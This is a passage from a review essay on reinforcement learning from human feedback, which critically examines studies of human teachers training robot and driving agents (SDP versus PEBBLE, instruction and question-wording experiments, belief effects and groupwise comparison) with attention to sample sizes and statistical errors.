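For the agent trained on human labels, the researchers had the annotator choose which saved version of the policy to keep, instead of using the formula's score. They flew that version on a real 220-gram drone, which completed the loops. Agents trained on the formula and on simulated labels, including the one from the earlier method, also completed them. The flights show that all four policies work outside the simulator, but not which one flies best. The researchers also used human labels to teach a vertical figure eight, for which they had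 written no formula.

### Showing volunteers the score

Most of the five volunteers in *Residual Reward Models* sometimes chose the segment with the lower return, even though the interface displayed each segment's return as a tiebreaker. Displaying the return probably makes people agree with it more often. Suppose a volunteer has a real preference on 70% of pairs and prefers the higher-return segment in 80% of those. If the returns are hidden and the volunteer guesses on the remaining pairs, overall agreement is 71%. If the volunteer uses the returns to settle those pairs, agreement rises to 86%, although their preferences have not changed. Agreement rates measured this way are therefore not comparable with those from studies that hide the return.

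However, showing volunteers the score makes their choices against it more informative. A volunteer who picked the lower-scoring clip probably did not just overlook which robot went further. These choices are good evidence that at least some people want something the formula leaves out, but five volunteers are too few to show how common this is.

Displaying the score also affects what the agent learns. When a volunteer uses the score to break a tie, the label carries information from the formula, including details that are invisible in the video. An agent trained on such labels may score well on the reference reward partly because the volunteers used that reward to choose. Researchers could measure the effect by hiding the score from half of the volunteers or on half of the pairs.

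### Judging agents without the formula

Yuan and colleagues list their evaluation's reliance on predefined rewards as an open problem, since real applications may not have such rewards. For driving, they also counted how often the car completed its route. Agents trained on crowd labels succeeded 71% of the time on average, compared with 63% for simulated labels and 70% for an eight-term formula that the researchers had revised several times. The crowd-trained agents were much better than the formula-trained ones at left turns (70% against 53%) and worse at cruising on a straight road (62% against 71%). With three runs per task, the averages are too close to show whether crowd labels or the formula worked better, but route completion is a measure that does not favour the formula by design.

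Success rates cannot measure style, so people have to judge it. Kim and colleagues compared videos of agents trained with different reward models, without knowing which was which, and preferred the agents trained with the transformer reward model. The judges were again the authors, so the test shows that the agents learned what the authors wanted. Yuan and colleagues set three walking robots to move in more or less human-like ways and asked five people to rank clips of them. All five identified the most human-like robot, and four identified the least human-like. This is encouraging but based on only three clips.

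For the drone, a more informative test would be to show the four flights to people who had neither labelled the training clips nor written the formula, and ask which they preferred.

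## Sixteen participants training agents live to compare two algorithms

Muslimani and Taylor tested an algorithm designed to need fewer answers by having 16 people teach agents live instead of labelling recordings. They argued that tests with people were essential, citing the Apple study's evidence that human and simulated teachers can lead to different results. They also counted how many researchers had run such tests.

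### Twenty-two studies out of 45

Muslimani and Taylor's count covers 45 studies of preference learning from 2012 to 2024. In 22 of them, people other than the authors gave feedback. Only nine of those 22 (41%) included non-experts, and Muslimani and Taylor judged that none gave enough information about participants' gender, ethnicity or education. Their table gives the number of participants for 18 of the 22 studies, ranging from 4 to 143 with a median of 19.

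These figures are approximate. The table lists a 2023 paper by Metcalf and colleagues twice, once with 40 participants and once with none. Counting it once leaves 21 or 22 studies out of 44, so the share could be exactly half. The table also lists 50 participants for the Apple study, but 2,033 people took part, and 50 was the number of opinions per pair. For the van study, it lists all 143 recruits, but the researchers kept only 50 of them. Correcting those two numbers would not change the median, because both studies would stay well above it.

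The list is also incomplete, since Muslimani and Taylor found papers through keyword searches and citations of two well-known papers. It omits the collection that Kim and colleagues labelled themselves and the one for which Yuan and colleagues hired about 100 crowd workers. Adding both would leave the share at about half. Muslimani and Taylor deliberately excluded purely theoretical papers, papers available only as preprints, and all work on language models. Their count therefore covers published research on robots, games and similar tasks, and is weak evidence of how often people test chatbots.

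A later review found similarly small samples. *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Coroiu, Vogt and colleagues, 2026) examined 20 studies in which people taught robots through comparisons, ratings, corrections or other feedback. It lists ten pilot studies with fewer than 25 participants and five larger studies, and notes that the larger samples did not represent the people who would use the robots. The review included only studies with real participants, so it cannot show how many researchers use none.

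Some recent studies describe their participants more fully. *Contrastive Learning from Exploratory Actions* (2025) reports the age, gender and ethnicity of its 42 participants, whose median self-rated familiarity with robotics was 3 out of 9. *CRED* (2026) gives the age and gender of 25 people. Both samples were still narrow, because both teams recruited at universities and the oldest participant in either study was 39.

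### PEBBLE, the method to beat

Muslimani and Taylor compared their algorithm with PEBBLE, a method by Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021), three of the four researchers behind B-Pref. PEBBLE makes two main changes to the method of Christiano and colleagues to help agents learn more from each answer.

The first was to let the agent explore before anyone answers a question. An untrained agent mostly twitches, and a person can say little about which of two twitches is better. A PEBBLE agent therefore starts by earning a reward for reaching unfamiliar situations:

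$$r = \log \lVert s - s_k \rVert$$

Here $s$ describes the robot's current situation, such as the positions and speeds of its joints, and $s_k$ is its $k$-th nearest neighbour among the situations the agent has already been in. The reward increases with the distance between them, so the agent has more varied behaviour to show when the questions begin.

The second change lets the agent keep learning from old experience. In preference learning, every update of the reward model makes the scores on stored experience obsolete, so PEBBLE rescores all of it each time. With 1,400 simulated answers, its agents did as well on three walking and running tasks as agents trained directly on the reference reward.

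Lee and colleagues did the teaching themselves in the experiments with human teachers, so the count lists PEBBLE as a study without outside participants. They taught the one-legged Hopper robot a backflip with 50 comparisons, while Christiano and colleagues had used 900. With 200 comparisons, they taught a two-legged robot to walk on both legs. An agent trained on the standard reward formula had earned the maximum score using only one leg. No behaviour took more than an hour of human time, but these teachers had designed the algorithm and presumably knew what kind of answers it needed.

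### Labelling the bad behaviour in advance

Muslimani and Taylor's algorithm, SDP (for "sub-optimal data pre-training"), starts from the observation that a robot moving at random is nearly always doing badly. Nobody has to watch it to know that. SDP therefore adds some steps before the first question:

1. The robot moves at random for 50,000 time steps.
2. The software gives every one of these steps the lowest possible reward, which is zero in these tasks, and trains the reward model to predict it.
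3. The agent learns from the same steps, then acts and learns for a while longer, so that its behaviour changes.
4. The person compares segments of the new behaviour only, and training continues as in PEBBLE.

In step 2 the reward model does not learn from comparisons. It minimises the average squared difference between its prediction $\hat{r}$ and the lowest reward $r_{\min}$ over all $N$ random steps:

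$$L = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \left( \hat{r}(s_i, a_i) - r_{\min} \right)^2$$

Without this training, the reward model would start with arbitrary scores for random behaviour, and people would have to use some of their answers to correct those scores.

Some of the zero rewards that SDP gives to random steps are wrong. Muslimani and Taylor looked up the true rewards of random steps in three tasks, where a single step can earn at most 1. A running robot never earned more than 0.007 and a two-legged walker never more than 0.3, but a four-legged robot sometimes earned almost 1. SDP still improved on PEBBLE with the four-legged robot, probably because the software rescores the random steps as the reward model learns from people's answers. When the researchers kept the zeros fixed throughout training, the walker did worse. SDP failed when they gave it recordings of a fully trained agent and labelled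 those zero, so it depends on the zero-labelled behaviour being mostly bad.

The researchers added SDP to PEBBLE and three related algorithms and used a simulated teacher to test all four on nine tasks. SDP significantly improved the final score or the speed of learning in 23 of the 36 combinations of algorithm and task.

To make the comparison fair, Muslimani and Taylor also gave PEBBLE the random data, but without the training on zeros. This may have put PEBBLE at a disadvantage. In the human study, the software picked segments at random for people to compare. If it picked evenly from the 50,000 random steps and the 9,000 steps of exploration that followed, about 85% of the segments in PEBBLE's first round showed random movement, and in roughly seven of the first ten questions both segments did. Lee and colleagues' original PEBBLE explores for 10,000 steps before the first question, without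 the 50,000 random steps. Adding a group of agents trained with that version would show how much of SDP's advantage came from giving PEBBLE the random data.

### What participants did

The human study used two simulated tasks. In one, the agent had to swing up a hanging pendulum and balance it. In the other, it had to do the same with a pole attached to a cart by moving the cart left and right. The researchers started with the pendulum task and added the cart task after finding the first very simple. Three people took part in both.

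Participants came in person and went through the instructions with a researcher. The instructions gave the goal and written advice on how to judge imperfect attempts. A clip in which the pole swung higher was better, even if both attempts were bad. A pole spinning rapidly in full circles was usually worse than one that barely moved. In the cart task, a pole that balanced and then fell was better than one that barely moved. Participants also watched examples of success and failure, asked questions and did a practice round.

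They then taught one agent with SDP and one with PEBBLE. The clips were about two seconds long and played one after the other. Participants could replay them as often as they liked before choosing one or calling them equal.

| | Pendulum | Cart and pole |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 7 | 12 |
| Comparisons per agent | 40 | 48 |
| Rounds of questions | 4 rounds of 10 | 6 rounds of 8 |
| Training steps between rounds | 20,000 | 20,000 |
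| Video per participant, without replays | 5.3 minutes | 6.4 minutes |

The researchers advised participants to give credit for swinging the pole higher long before the agent could balance it, which is a form of reward shaping. Part of the teaching therefore came from the researchers, as it did with the instructions for the 2017 robots. Participants presumably followed the same advice for both agents, so it should not have favoured either algorithm. However, the scores show how well people can teach after a briefing from the researchers, and a newcomer without one might do worse.

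### Where the hour went

Each session took 1 to 1.5 hours, and answering questions probably filled only a small part of it. The paper does not break the sessions down, so this is an inference from the table. A participant in the cart task made 96 comparisons for the two agents and watched 6.4 minutes of video. If each choice took another four seconds, the total would be about 13 minutes, or about 11 minutes for the pendulum task. That would be 12% to 21% of a session, and less than a third even if participants replayed every clip once.

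The instructions, examples, practice round and final questionnaire took some of the remaining time, and participants probably spent much of the rest waiting for the agents to train. If the computer ran 100 training steps a second, for example, the five gaps between rounds in the cart task would take 17 minutes per agent, or 33 minutes in total if the agents trained one after the other.

The 19 sessions took 19 to 28.5 hours in total and produced about 1,700 answers. Each answer therefore took 40 to 60 seconds of a participant's time, while the 2017 contractors needed three to five seconds to judge a pair. The contractors' figure leaves out waiting and preparation, so the difference is mostly the overhead of organising live sessions. A researcher also had to be present for at least part of each session.

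A participant with two agents could avoid some of the waiting by answering questions about one while the other trained. But an agent still needs time to change its behaviour between rounds, or the next questions would show much the same behaviour as the last.

Each session can yield more agents when people give feedback on recorded segments instead of training agents live. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, a later study from the same laboratory, trained five reward models and five agents on each person's ratings, whereas Muslimani and Taylor got one agent per algorithm from each session.

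### Did SDP win?

The researchers scored every agent on the reference reward. They compared final scores and the area under the learning curve, which adds up an agent's scores throughout training and so favours fast learners. On each task, SDP was significantly better than PEBBLE on at least one of these measures (p < 0.05). The two algorithms' results with human feedback appear only in a chart, so the size of SDP's advantage is hard to state precisely.

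The evidence is still stronger than in the Atari studies, which had one human-taught run per game. Here, SDP and PEBBLE each had seven runs on the pendulum and twelve on the cart.

Accepting a significant result on either of two measures makes a false positive more likely. If the algorithms were equally good, each measure would have a 5% chance of favouring SDP by luck, and the chance that at least one did so could be almost 10%. The chance of this happening on both tasks would be about 1%. Luck is therefore unlikely to explain the overall result, although it could explain the result on one task.

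The tests may also have been more lenient than usual. In the simulated experiments, the p-values are above 0.5 wherever SDP scored lower than the algorithm it was meant to improve, which suggests one-sided tests, which can detect only an improvement. If the researchers tested the human results the same way, their 5% threshold corresponds to 10% in a two-sided test.

Muslimani and Taylor call their design between-subjects, but it is within-subjects because each participant trained both agents. A careful teacher probably improves both agents, so the fairest test uses the difference between each person's two scores. The paper instead describes Welch's t-test, which treats the scores as coming from two separate groups. If the two scores had a correlation of 0.5 across participants, using the pairs would cut the uncertainty about the average difference by about 29%. A paired test might have given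 clearer evidence for SDP.

The order in which participants taught the two agents may also have affected the result. If most taught the PEBBLE agent first, practice could have improved SDP's results. The published protocol does not specify the order, or whether participants switched between agents during the session.

### Two poles and a short session

Muslimani and Taylor chose tasks that agents could learn from few comparisons, to limit the time each person had to give. The harder tasks in their simulated experiments would have taken people longer. A four-legged robot learned to walk from 500 comparisons in 25 rounds. At 100 training steps a second, the waits between rounds would total 80 minutes per agent. A robot arm learning to use a hammer needed 7,500 comparisons, which would take almost 17 hours per agent to answer at eight seconds each.

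The choice of tasks limits what the study can show about SDP. Swinging up the pole on the cart was also one of the nine simulated tasks, and SDP did particularly well on it. With 48 simulated answers, adding SDP raised PEBBLE's average final score from 226 to 534, out of a possible 1,000. On a running task with 200 answers, the average rose from 583 to 705, but the increase was not statistically significant. People may get a smaller benefit from SDP, or none, on tasks where it helps less with simulated answers.

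Easy tasks also leave little room for people's preferences to differ from the reference reward. Anyone can see whether a pole is upright, and participants knew from the instructions that it should be. Judging a gait is harder, and in the Apple study the crowd's answers matched the simulated teacher's on only 58% of the first questions about running.

Muslimani and Taylor report that SDP performed consistently in the cart task whether the teacher was a person or a program, and conclude that simulated results can carry over to people. That conclusion seems right for this task. Agents taught by computer scientists averaged a final score of 614, and those taught by other participants averaged 649. Both scores are above the 534 from the main simulated experiment, but they don't show that people teach better, because the agents in the human study had larger neural networks and trained for 300,000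 steps instead of 500,000.

### Twelve AI researchers and four others

The study describes its participants in more detail than any of the studies in the count. Nine were men and seven were women. Thirteen were aged 18 to 30 and three were 50 to 70. Six were South Asian, four White, three East Asian, two Middle Eastern or North African, and one multiracial. Three had a high school diploma, and the others had bachelor's or master's degrees. Twelve had expertise in AI or machine learning, one in another area of computer science, and three in other fields.

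Muslimani and Taylor found no significant differences in SDP's results by gender, age, education or computing background. They call this encouraging for "non-expert users across diverse demographics". But only three participants came from outside computer science, too few to show how well non-experts can use the algorithm.

When groups are this small, finding no significant difference is also weak evidence that they are equal. If three of the twelve people in the cart task belonged to one group and nine to another, a standard test would have at least an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it was about 2.1 standard deviations or more, which is very large. The study would probably miss a difference half that size, even though it would matter a great deal in practice.

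Some of the measured differences were in fact large. The table shows average areas under the learning curve for agents trained with SDP.

| Task and comparison | Lower average | Higher average | Gap | Reported p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart, education | 6,248 (high school) | 11,045 (degree) | 43% | 0.794 |
| Cart, gender | 8,720 (women) | 11,770 (men) | 26% | 0.085 |
| Pendulum, education | 7,678 (high school) | 10,189 (degree) | 25% | 0.742 |
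| Pendulum, background | 7,678 (other fields) | 10,189 (computing) | 25% | 0.258 |

The last two rows have the same averages, so the pendulum participants without a degree were almost certainly the same people as those from outside computing. The same data should give the same p-value, but the reported values are 0.742 and 0.258, which add to 1. This happens when one p-value comes from testing whether a group did better and the other from testing whether it did worse. A two-sided test would give about 0.52 for both.

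The p-value of 0.794 for education in the cart task probably has the same cause. Participants without a degree did worse, but the test was apparently for an advantage, which makes the gap look negligible. Testing for a disadvantage would give about 0.21. That is still not significant, but the result rules out very little, because combining the two groups' margins of error gives a range from a small advantage for participants without a degree to a deficit of more than 90%.

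None of this shows that women or people without degrees are worse teachers, because with so few people, one or two unlucky training runs could produce gaps of this size. To support a claim that the groups teach equally well, researchers would have to decide in advance how small a difference would be unimportant, then recruit enough people to rule out anything larger.

The demographic tests also covered only the performance of SDP agents. Testing whether SDP helps different groups equally requires measuring its advantage over PEBBLE for each participant. The researchers could calculate that advantage from their existing data, because every participant taught both agents.

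## Instructing the teacher and rewording the question

Muslimani and Taylor told their participants how to judge imperfect attempts, and the 2017 contractors also had written instructions. Neither study had a group without instructions, so neither shows how much the instructions affected the answers. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested this by giving different groups different information, training or questions.

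Every algorithm in this field assumes something about how people choose. Researchers who find the assumption inaccurate usually look for a better one, but this team kept it and tried to make people's answers fit it. Their reason was practical, since partial return, the money a van makes within a clip, is much easier for an algorithm to handle than regret, which measures how far the driving falls short of the best available. If people could learn to judge by partial return, researchers could use the simpler algorithm.

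The first version of the paper, from January 2025, described three experiments, and the version that Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues published in 2026 describes five. All of them used the delivery-van game or a variant, and participants again learned the prices first. The table shows how often each account correctly predicted people's answers, with and without the intervention. The last column shows whether rewards learned from the treated group's answers led to good driving more often than those learned from the control group's.

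| Intervention | Target account | People (treated, control) | Match, control | Match, treated | Learned driving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number on screen | Partial return | 39, 42 | 48.6% | 75.3% | better |
| Number on screen | Regret | 43, 42 | 55.9% | 75.8% | better |
| Training | Partial return | 10, 10 | 53.7% | 75.5% | worse |
| Training | Regret | 10, 10 | 68.8% | 75.4% | better |
| Training, new game | Partial return | 10, 10 | 60.0% | 86.3% | better |
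| Training, new game | Regret | 10, 10 | 72.9% | 72.6% | better |
| Question only | Partial return | 9, 9 | 54.8% | 65.2% | better |
| Question only | Regret | 9, 9 | 69.9% | 68.7% | better |
| Question only, game with chance | Outcome | 10, 10 | 67.8% | 69.4% | better |
| Question only, game with chance | Regret | 10, 10 | 65.9% | 61.2% | mixed |

### Numbers beside the clips

In the first experiment, one group saw each segment's partial return beside the clip, another saw its regret, and the control group saw no number. The participants, recruited from Amazon Mechanical Turk, each compared 35 to 50 pairs. The researchers did not tell them to use the numbers, but both groups' answers shifted substantially towards the preference model based on the number they saw (p < 0.01 for each).

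Nobody could use this method to teach a real agent, because the software would already need to know the reward that the person is supposed to convey. The researchers present it as proof that answers can be shifted. About a quarter of the answers still did not match the account when the relevant number was on the screen, which suggests a limit to how far answers can be shifted.

The better driving in this experiment is harder to interpret because the groups answered different mixes of questions. As in the original van study, the researchers added a second round of pairs in which only one van finished the game, to help the partial-return account. These pairs made up 46% of the partial-return group's questions and 41% of the regret group's, but only 21% of the control group's. Before learning from the answers, the researchers randomly cut all three sets to the same size, which would have left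 the mixes roughly unchanged. Some of the partial-return group's advantage could therefore have come from more useful questions.

### Lessons in calculation

The second experiment needed no hidden information. Ten workers from Prolific learned to calculate partial return, ten learned to calculate regret, and ten received only the ordinary lessons about the game. Each person then compared 50 pairs, and each group covered the same 500 pairs.

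The partial-return group learned to work out a van's "score so far" and practised on three drives, with corrections. They then judged 18 practice pairs: six before hearing any rule, six after a worked example, and six after a warning about what to ignore, such as whether a van looked likely to earn more later. The regret group judged the same practice pairs but learned to choose the van with the "biggest possible final score", meaning the money made so far plus the most it could still make. Both vans in a pair started from the same cell, so this rule ranks them exactly as regret does. Sessions with this training took about half an hour, twice as long as sessions without it.

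The match with partial return rose by 22 percentage points, and the match with regret by 7. The regret group had less room to improve because untrained people already tended to judge by regret.

The groups also differed in the question they answered. The control group was asked "Which path do you prefer?", while trained participants had to say which path had the highest score so far, or the highest possible final score. The experiment therefore cannot separate the effect of the lessons from the effect of the question. The trained participants were also not stating a preference, since their questions had correct answers that anyone could calculate from the price list.

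### A second game

A real teacher would have to learn the rule in one setting and use it in another. In the third experiment, new groups of ten had the same lessons with the van and then compared clips from a space game with different scoring. For example, players lost 15 points for flying through an asteroid field, while driving on brick had cost $2. The control group learned how both games worked but was not taught either rule.

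The partial-return group used its rule in the new game, and its match rate rose from 60% to 86%. The regret group's answers did not shift. On seven-point scales, its members reported more trouble staying focused than the partial-return group (2.4 against 1.2) and less skill at working out the quantity they had learned (4.6 against 6.0). The researchers conclude that learning regret and then a second game tired people out.

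The ratings support only part of this explanation. A score of 2.4 is near the "very easy" end of the scale, so exhaustion seems unlikely. The lower rating for skill suggests that people had trouble finding the best possible final score, which requires planning a good route on an unfamiliar map, whereas adding up the points in a clip is equally easy in any game. The control group's answers also matched regret 73% of the time, close to the 75% that trained people had reached in the van game, so training may have had little room to improve them. The researchers suggest teaching people to judge regret by intuition instead of calculation, since untrained people seem to do something like this already.

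### Better answers, worse driving

In the van game, training people to judge by partial return made their answers fit the algorithm's assumption much better, but the reward learned from those answers led to near-optimal driving less often than the reward learned from the control group's answers.

The researchers blame the choice of questions. They had generated most of the segments from random moves, and only 72 of the 500 pairs showed one van finishing early while the other kept going. To test this explanation, they added 50 pairs in which one van reached the destination early, with answers from a simulated teacher. The algorithm then produced near-optimal driving more often from every group's answers. So the shortage of such pairs was at least part of the problem, and more accurate answers to the existing questions could not have fixed it.

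The algorithm that assumed partial return did better with answers from the regret group, who had learned to follow a different rule. Earlier work by Knox and colleagues offers a possible reason. When answers follow regret, this algorithm in effect learns how far each move falls short of the best one, and an agent that always picks the move with the smallest shortfall drives well. If that happened here, which the researchers have not tested, training people to judge by partial return removed information the algorithm could have used.

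In the space game, the regret group's answers fitted regret no better than the control group's, yet the learned reward led to good behaviour more often. That improvement may be luck. The researchers judged all the driving results by comparing curves, without significance tests. Their ten repetitions of each analysis reused the same people's answers.

### Changing only the question

Training people takes time, so the fourth experiment changed only the wording of the question. Nine people saw "Which path do you prefer?", nine saw "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" and nine saw "Which path reflects better decision-making?" The researchers chose the last two by ranking and voting on their own suggestions, and did not report testing the candidates with participants.

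Asking about immediate outcomes raised the match with partial return from 55% to 65%. Asking about decision-making had no clear effect on the match with regret (p = 0.69). People asked about immediate outcomes still took the van's prospects into account. Both rewordings led to good driving somewhat more often.

The fifth experiment added tunnels that carried the van to a random place at no cost. Entering a tunnel is a good bet far from the destination and a bad one close to it. This makes it possible to distinguish people who judge a decision from people who judge its outcome, which the original game did not allow. With the neutral question, the outcome account predicted 68% of answers and the regret account, which ignores luck, predicted 66%. The difference is too small to favour either account, especially with ten people.

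Rewording the question in this game had small and unexpected effects. The researchers hoped that asking "Which path do you prefer to start with?" would make people think about where the van ended up. The question significantly improved the fit of the regret account instead, with no significant improvement for the outcome account. The question about decision-making was meant to favour regret, but it lowered the share of answers that regret predicted, although not significantly. Researchers who want to use wording to steer people would have to test each question on their own task.

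In their first abstract, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues reported significant effects for every type of intervention. In the published abstract, they qualified this with "for at least one preference model".

### Five hundred answers from ten people

The tests behind these results treat every answer as independent, even when the same person gave 50 of them. In the first experiment, the researchers used the Mann-Whitney test, which compares every member of one group with every member of the other. With groups of 39 and 42 people, its statistic could not exceed 1,638. The reported value is 1,418,607, so the test must have compared individual answers rather than people.

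This matters because people have habits. Someone who is good at planning routes will agree with regret on many questions, so 50 answers from one person carry less information about the effect of training than 50 answers from 50 people. Suppose individuals' underlying match rates vary with a standard deviation of ten percentage points. A rough calculation that allows for this gives the following results:

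| Effect | Gap in match rate | p-value if answers are independent | p-value allowing for differences between people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training, partial return | 21.8 points | below 0.001 | below 0.001 |
| Training, regret | 6.6 points | 0.02 | about 0.2 |
| Question about immediate outcomes | 10.4 points | 0.002 | about 0.09 |

The large shifts towards partial return would remain, as would both results from showing the numbers, but the gain from regret training and the effect of wording might not. Using the same pairs in every group makes the comparison fairer, but it does not account for differences between people.

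Some of the reported p-values also don't match the published percentages. For regret training, the paper reports 0.0025, but the percentages imply about 0.02. For partial-return training in the space game, it reports 0.049, but a gap of 26 points on roughly 500 answers per group should give a p-value far below 0.001. The researchers have released their data, so others could repeat the analysis with one score per person.

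The exclusions also complicate the comparison between groups. Participants took a quiz on the rules after finishing the comparisons, so training could affect who passed. In the training experiment, the researchers excluded 9 of the 19 people in the control group, 9 of 19 in the partial-return group and only 1 of 11 in the regret group. Practice at working out the best possible final score probably helped people understand the game. The control results therefore come from the half of the group that understood the game best, while the regret results come from almost everyone. This would tend to hide a benefit of regret training, so the true gain could be larger than 7 points.

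As in the original study, the researchers also removed anyone who preferred a van that hit a sheep, which raises the match rates in every group. In the wording experiment, they excluded 33 of 60 people, at similar rates across groups. The results therefore describe only the minority who understood the game well, and rewording might affect other people differently. The researchers lost the records of whom they excluded from the experiment with numbers on the screen, so nobody can check whether its groups were affected equally.

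### What people think the agent can do

Regret assumes that people imagine perfect behaviour after a clip ends. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, proposed that people instead imagine what this particular agent would do. Knox, who led the van study, is a co-author of this paper and of the one on training and wording. In their account, a person scores a segment by

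$$\sum_{t} \left[\,Q^{b}(s_t, a_t) - V^{b}(s_t)\right]$$

where $b$ is the behaviour that the person expects from the agent. $V^{b}(s_t)$ is the average result of behaving that way from the current position, and $Q^{b}(s_t, a_t)$ is the average result of taking action $a_t$ first. If the person expects perfection, the formula is just regret with the sign reversed.

Suppose one car takes a short road along a cliff and another takes a longer road inland. The cliff road is better for a perfect driver, but if the driver sometimes swerves, a teacher who prefers that road is encouraging the driver to risk going off the cliff.

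To test the idea with people, Dandekar and colleagues recruited 259 participants for a study of simulated self-driving cars. One group first watched a video of the car obeying the law and overtaking a slower car. A second group watched it drift across lanes and crash into obstacles, and a third saw no video. Each participant then compared 15 pairs of clips. All the clips showed legal driving, but in each pair one car saved time with a maneuver that could go wrong if done badly, and the other drove more cautiously.

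People who had watched the crashes preferred cautious driving more than those who had watched the good driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small (Cliff's delta = 0.31). Assuming no ties, a randomly chosen person who had seen the crashes would have a more cautious average than a randomly chosen person who had seen the good driving about 66% of the time. The group that saw no video did not differ significantly from either of the others.

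Unlike the tests on the van game, this one used a single average score per person, so repeated answers did not inflate the sample. But other choices could have affected the result. The researchers kept only the 146 of 259 participants who strongly preferred, with extreme confidence, normal driving to both a crash and running a red light. They then removed eight at random to make the groups equal, which the test does not require. From the remaining 138, they analysed only the answers given with extreme confidence.

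Dandekar and colleagues defend the last step by noting that unsure answers on such platforms often come from people who are rushing or have lost interest. They expect a less conservative analysis to strengthen the result. However, a careful person can also be unsure whether a car could overtake, and the videos may have changed which questions people felt sure about. The paper does not report the result for all answers, which would show whether the filter affected it.

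It is also uncertain whether the videos worked by changing beliefs about the car. After the videos, participants wrote down which skills the car should learn, and the AI model GPT-4 rated the crash group's comments lower for safety. This suggests that their opinions did change. But watching a crash could also make people more nervous about driving in general. The good video also showed the car overtaking much as it did in one of the comparisons, so viewers may have taken it as a sign of what the researchers wanted. Showing another group a different car crashing would help to separate these explanations.

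No agent learned from these answers. The evidence that a teacher's beliefs affect learning comes from a simulated teacher on a small grid with cliffs, where the agent made a fixed share of its moves at random. When half the moves were random, the average return was −7.4 with a teacher that knew this and −8.5 with a teacher that expected flawless moves. Correct beliefs gave the best result at three of the four error rates. At the fourth, where 10% of moves were random, expecting flawless moves worked better (3.1 against 1.5).

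Dandekar and colleagues recommend telling teachers about an agent's known limitations and showing them recordings of its current behaviour at intervals during training. They consider this informative if the recordings are unfiltered and representative, but manipulative if they are selected to hide the agent's failures and so steer teachers towards answers that someone else wants.

### Less noise or a different measurement?

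Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues maintain that their interventions change only how people turn their goals into choices, not the goals themselves. They also address the worry that training simply taught people the prices in the game. They point out that everyone in the analysis had passed the quiz, and argue that if one group had merely understood the prices better, its answers should have fitted both accounts better than the other groups' did.

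The quiz is weak support, because many more people passed it after regret training. The second argument is stronger, at least for partial return. The regret model fitted the preferences of people trained to judge by partial return worse than it fitted the control group's, and better knowledge of the prices would not explain that. But this also counts against the idea that training only removes noise. If training had just made people more careful, they would not have moved away from regret, which described them best beforehand, and started answering a different question.

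That need not be a fault if the teachers' answers match what the algorithm assumes. An algorithm that assumes partial return could benefit from teachers who answer in those terms, provided that it also asks the questions it needs to recover the goal.

Participants rated their agreement with the rule they were taught from 1 (always disagreed) to 7 (always agreed). The average was 4.2 for people trained on partial return and 6.3 for those trained on regret. Many in the first group were apparently choosing clips they did not think were better. This did no harm in the van game, because the researchers had set the goal and could check the answers against it. But a person teaching a household robot might reject the rule because it leaves out something they care about, and training them to follow it anyway would remove that information from the labels.

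*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) raises a related concern about ratings of language-model answers. It argues that people often construct an opinion when someone asks for it, and that a genuine preference should stay the same over time and across equivalent wordings. The van experiments do not test this, because "Which path do you prefer?" and "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" are not equivalent. Someone with stable preferences who read both questions properly could answer them differently. A fairer test would compare two neutral wordings, such as "Which path do you prefer?" and "Which shows better behavior?", on the same pairs. The researchers used both, but in different experiments with different pairs.

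Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also suggest collecting answers under more than one rule. Answers based on partial return show that winning a lottery is better than losing, and answers based on regret show that buying the ticket was a mistake. If each answer were labeled with the question asked, an algorithm could learn from both sets without treating either as a noisy version of the other.

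## The burden of pairwise comparison and alternatives to it

Lessons like those in the van experiments take up more of a teacher's time. Other researchers have tried to reduce the teacher's work, either by getting more from each answer or by replacing comparisons altogether. Two studies measured the teacher's effort. One asked reinforcement learning experts to compare whole groups of clips, and the other let people with paralysis describe in their own words what they wanted from a robot.

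### Comparing groups of clips

In *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues (2025) objected that ordinary pairwise comparison is slow and that the software alone decides which clips a person sees. Their interface has two linked panels. One shows all the clips from the latest round of training in a ring-shaped chart, with similar movements grouped in nested clusters. The user clicks a cluster to select a whole group, or a single clip to add or remove it. The other panel plays the two selected groups, and the user can remove clips that don't belong before picking the better group.

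Coloured lines across the ring mark past comparisons, and grey lines suggest new ones. To choose its suggestions, the software gives each pair of groups a score:

$$s = \frac{v_{\text{between}}}{r \, v_{\text{within}}}$$

Here $v_{\text{between}}$ measures how much three reward models disagree about pairs with one clip from each group, and $v_{\text{within}}$ measures how much they disagree about pairs from the same group. The ratio $r$ is the larger group's size divided by the smaller's. If $v_{\text{between}}$ is 0.6 and $v_{\text{within}}$ is 0.2, two groups of equal size score 3, but the score falls to 1.5 if one group is twice as large. The software therefore favours uniform groups of similar size whose relative merits are uncertain.

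Each choice produces several labels for the reward model. A choice between a group of five clips and a group of three could produce 15 labels, one for every possible pair, but the software draws only five pairs and uses every clip at least once. When Kompatscher and colleagues tried using all the pairs, their agents often got stuck with mediocre behaviour.

### More labels in the same time

Ten people with at least a year's experience of reinforcement learning tested the interface against an ordinary pairwise one. Eight of them already knew about learning from human feedback. All ten taught the Hopper robot to move to the right, following much the same instructions as the 2017 contractors. Each person used both interfaces, and the researchers varied the order.

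After half an hour of training, participants spent about 35 minutes with each tool. They gave feedback in seven three-minute rounds, and the agent trained for about two minutes after each round. Including a final interview, the study took about two hours, and participants spent 42 minutes of that time giving feedback.

| Average per participant | Pairs | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| Labels in 21 minutes | 204 | 381 |
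| Labels that contradicted the reference reward | 12.8% | 10.8% |
| Agent's final reward | 648 | 1,043 |

Participants produced more labels with the groupwise tool. Kompatscher et al. give each person's counts in the journal version of their paper, and the groupwise count was higher for nine of the ten. A paired test on those counts gives a p-value of about 0.001.

But each choice produces several of these labels, which all reflect one opinion. If the groups had four clips each, for example, 381 labels would come from about 95 choices. In simulations that gave each method the same number of labels, agents trained on groups chosen by the software did worse than agents trained on pairs (p = 0.035). A label from a group comparison can therefore be less useful than one from an ordinary comparison, so the advantage has to come from having more labels or choosing better groups.

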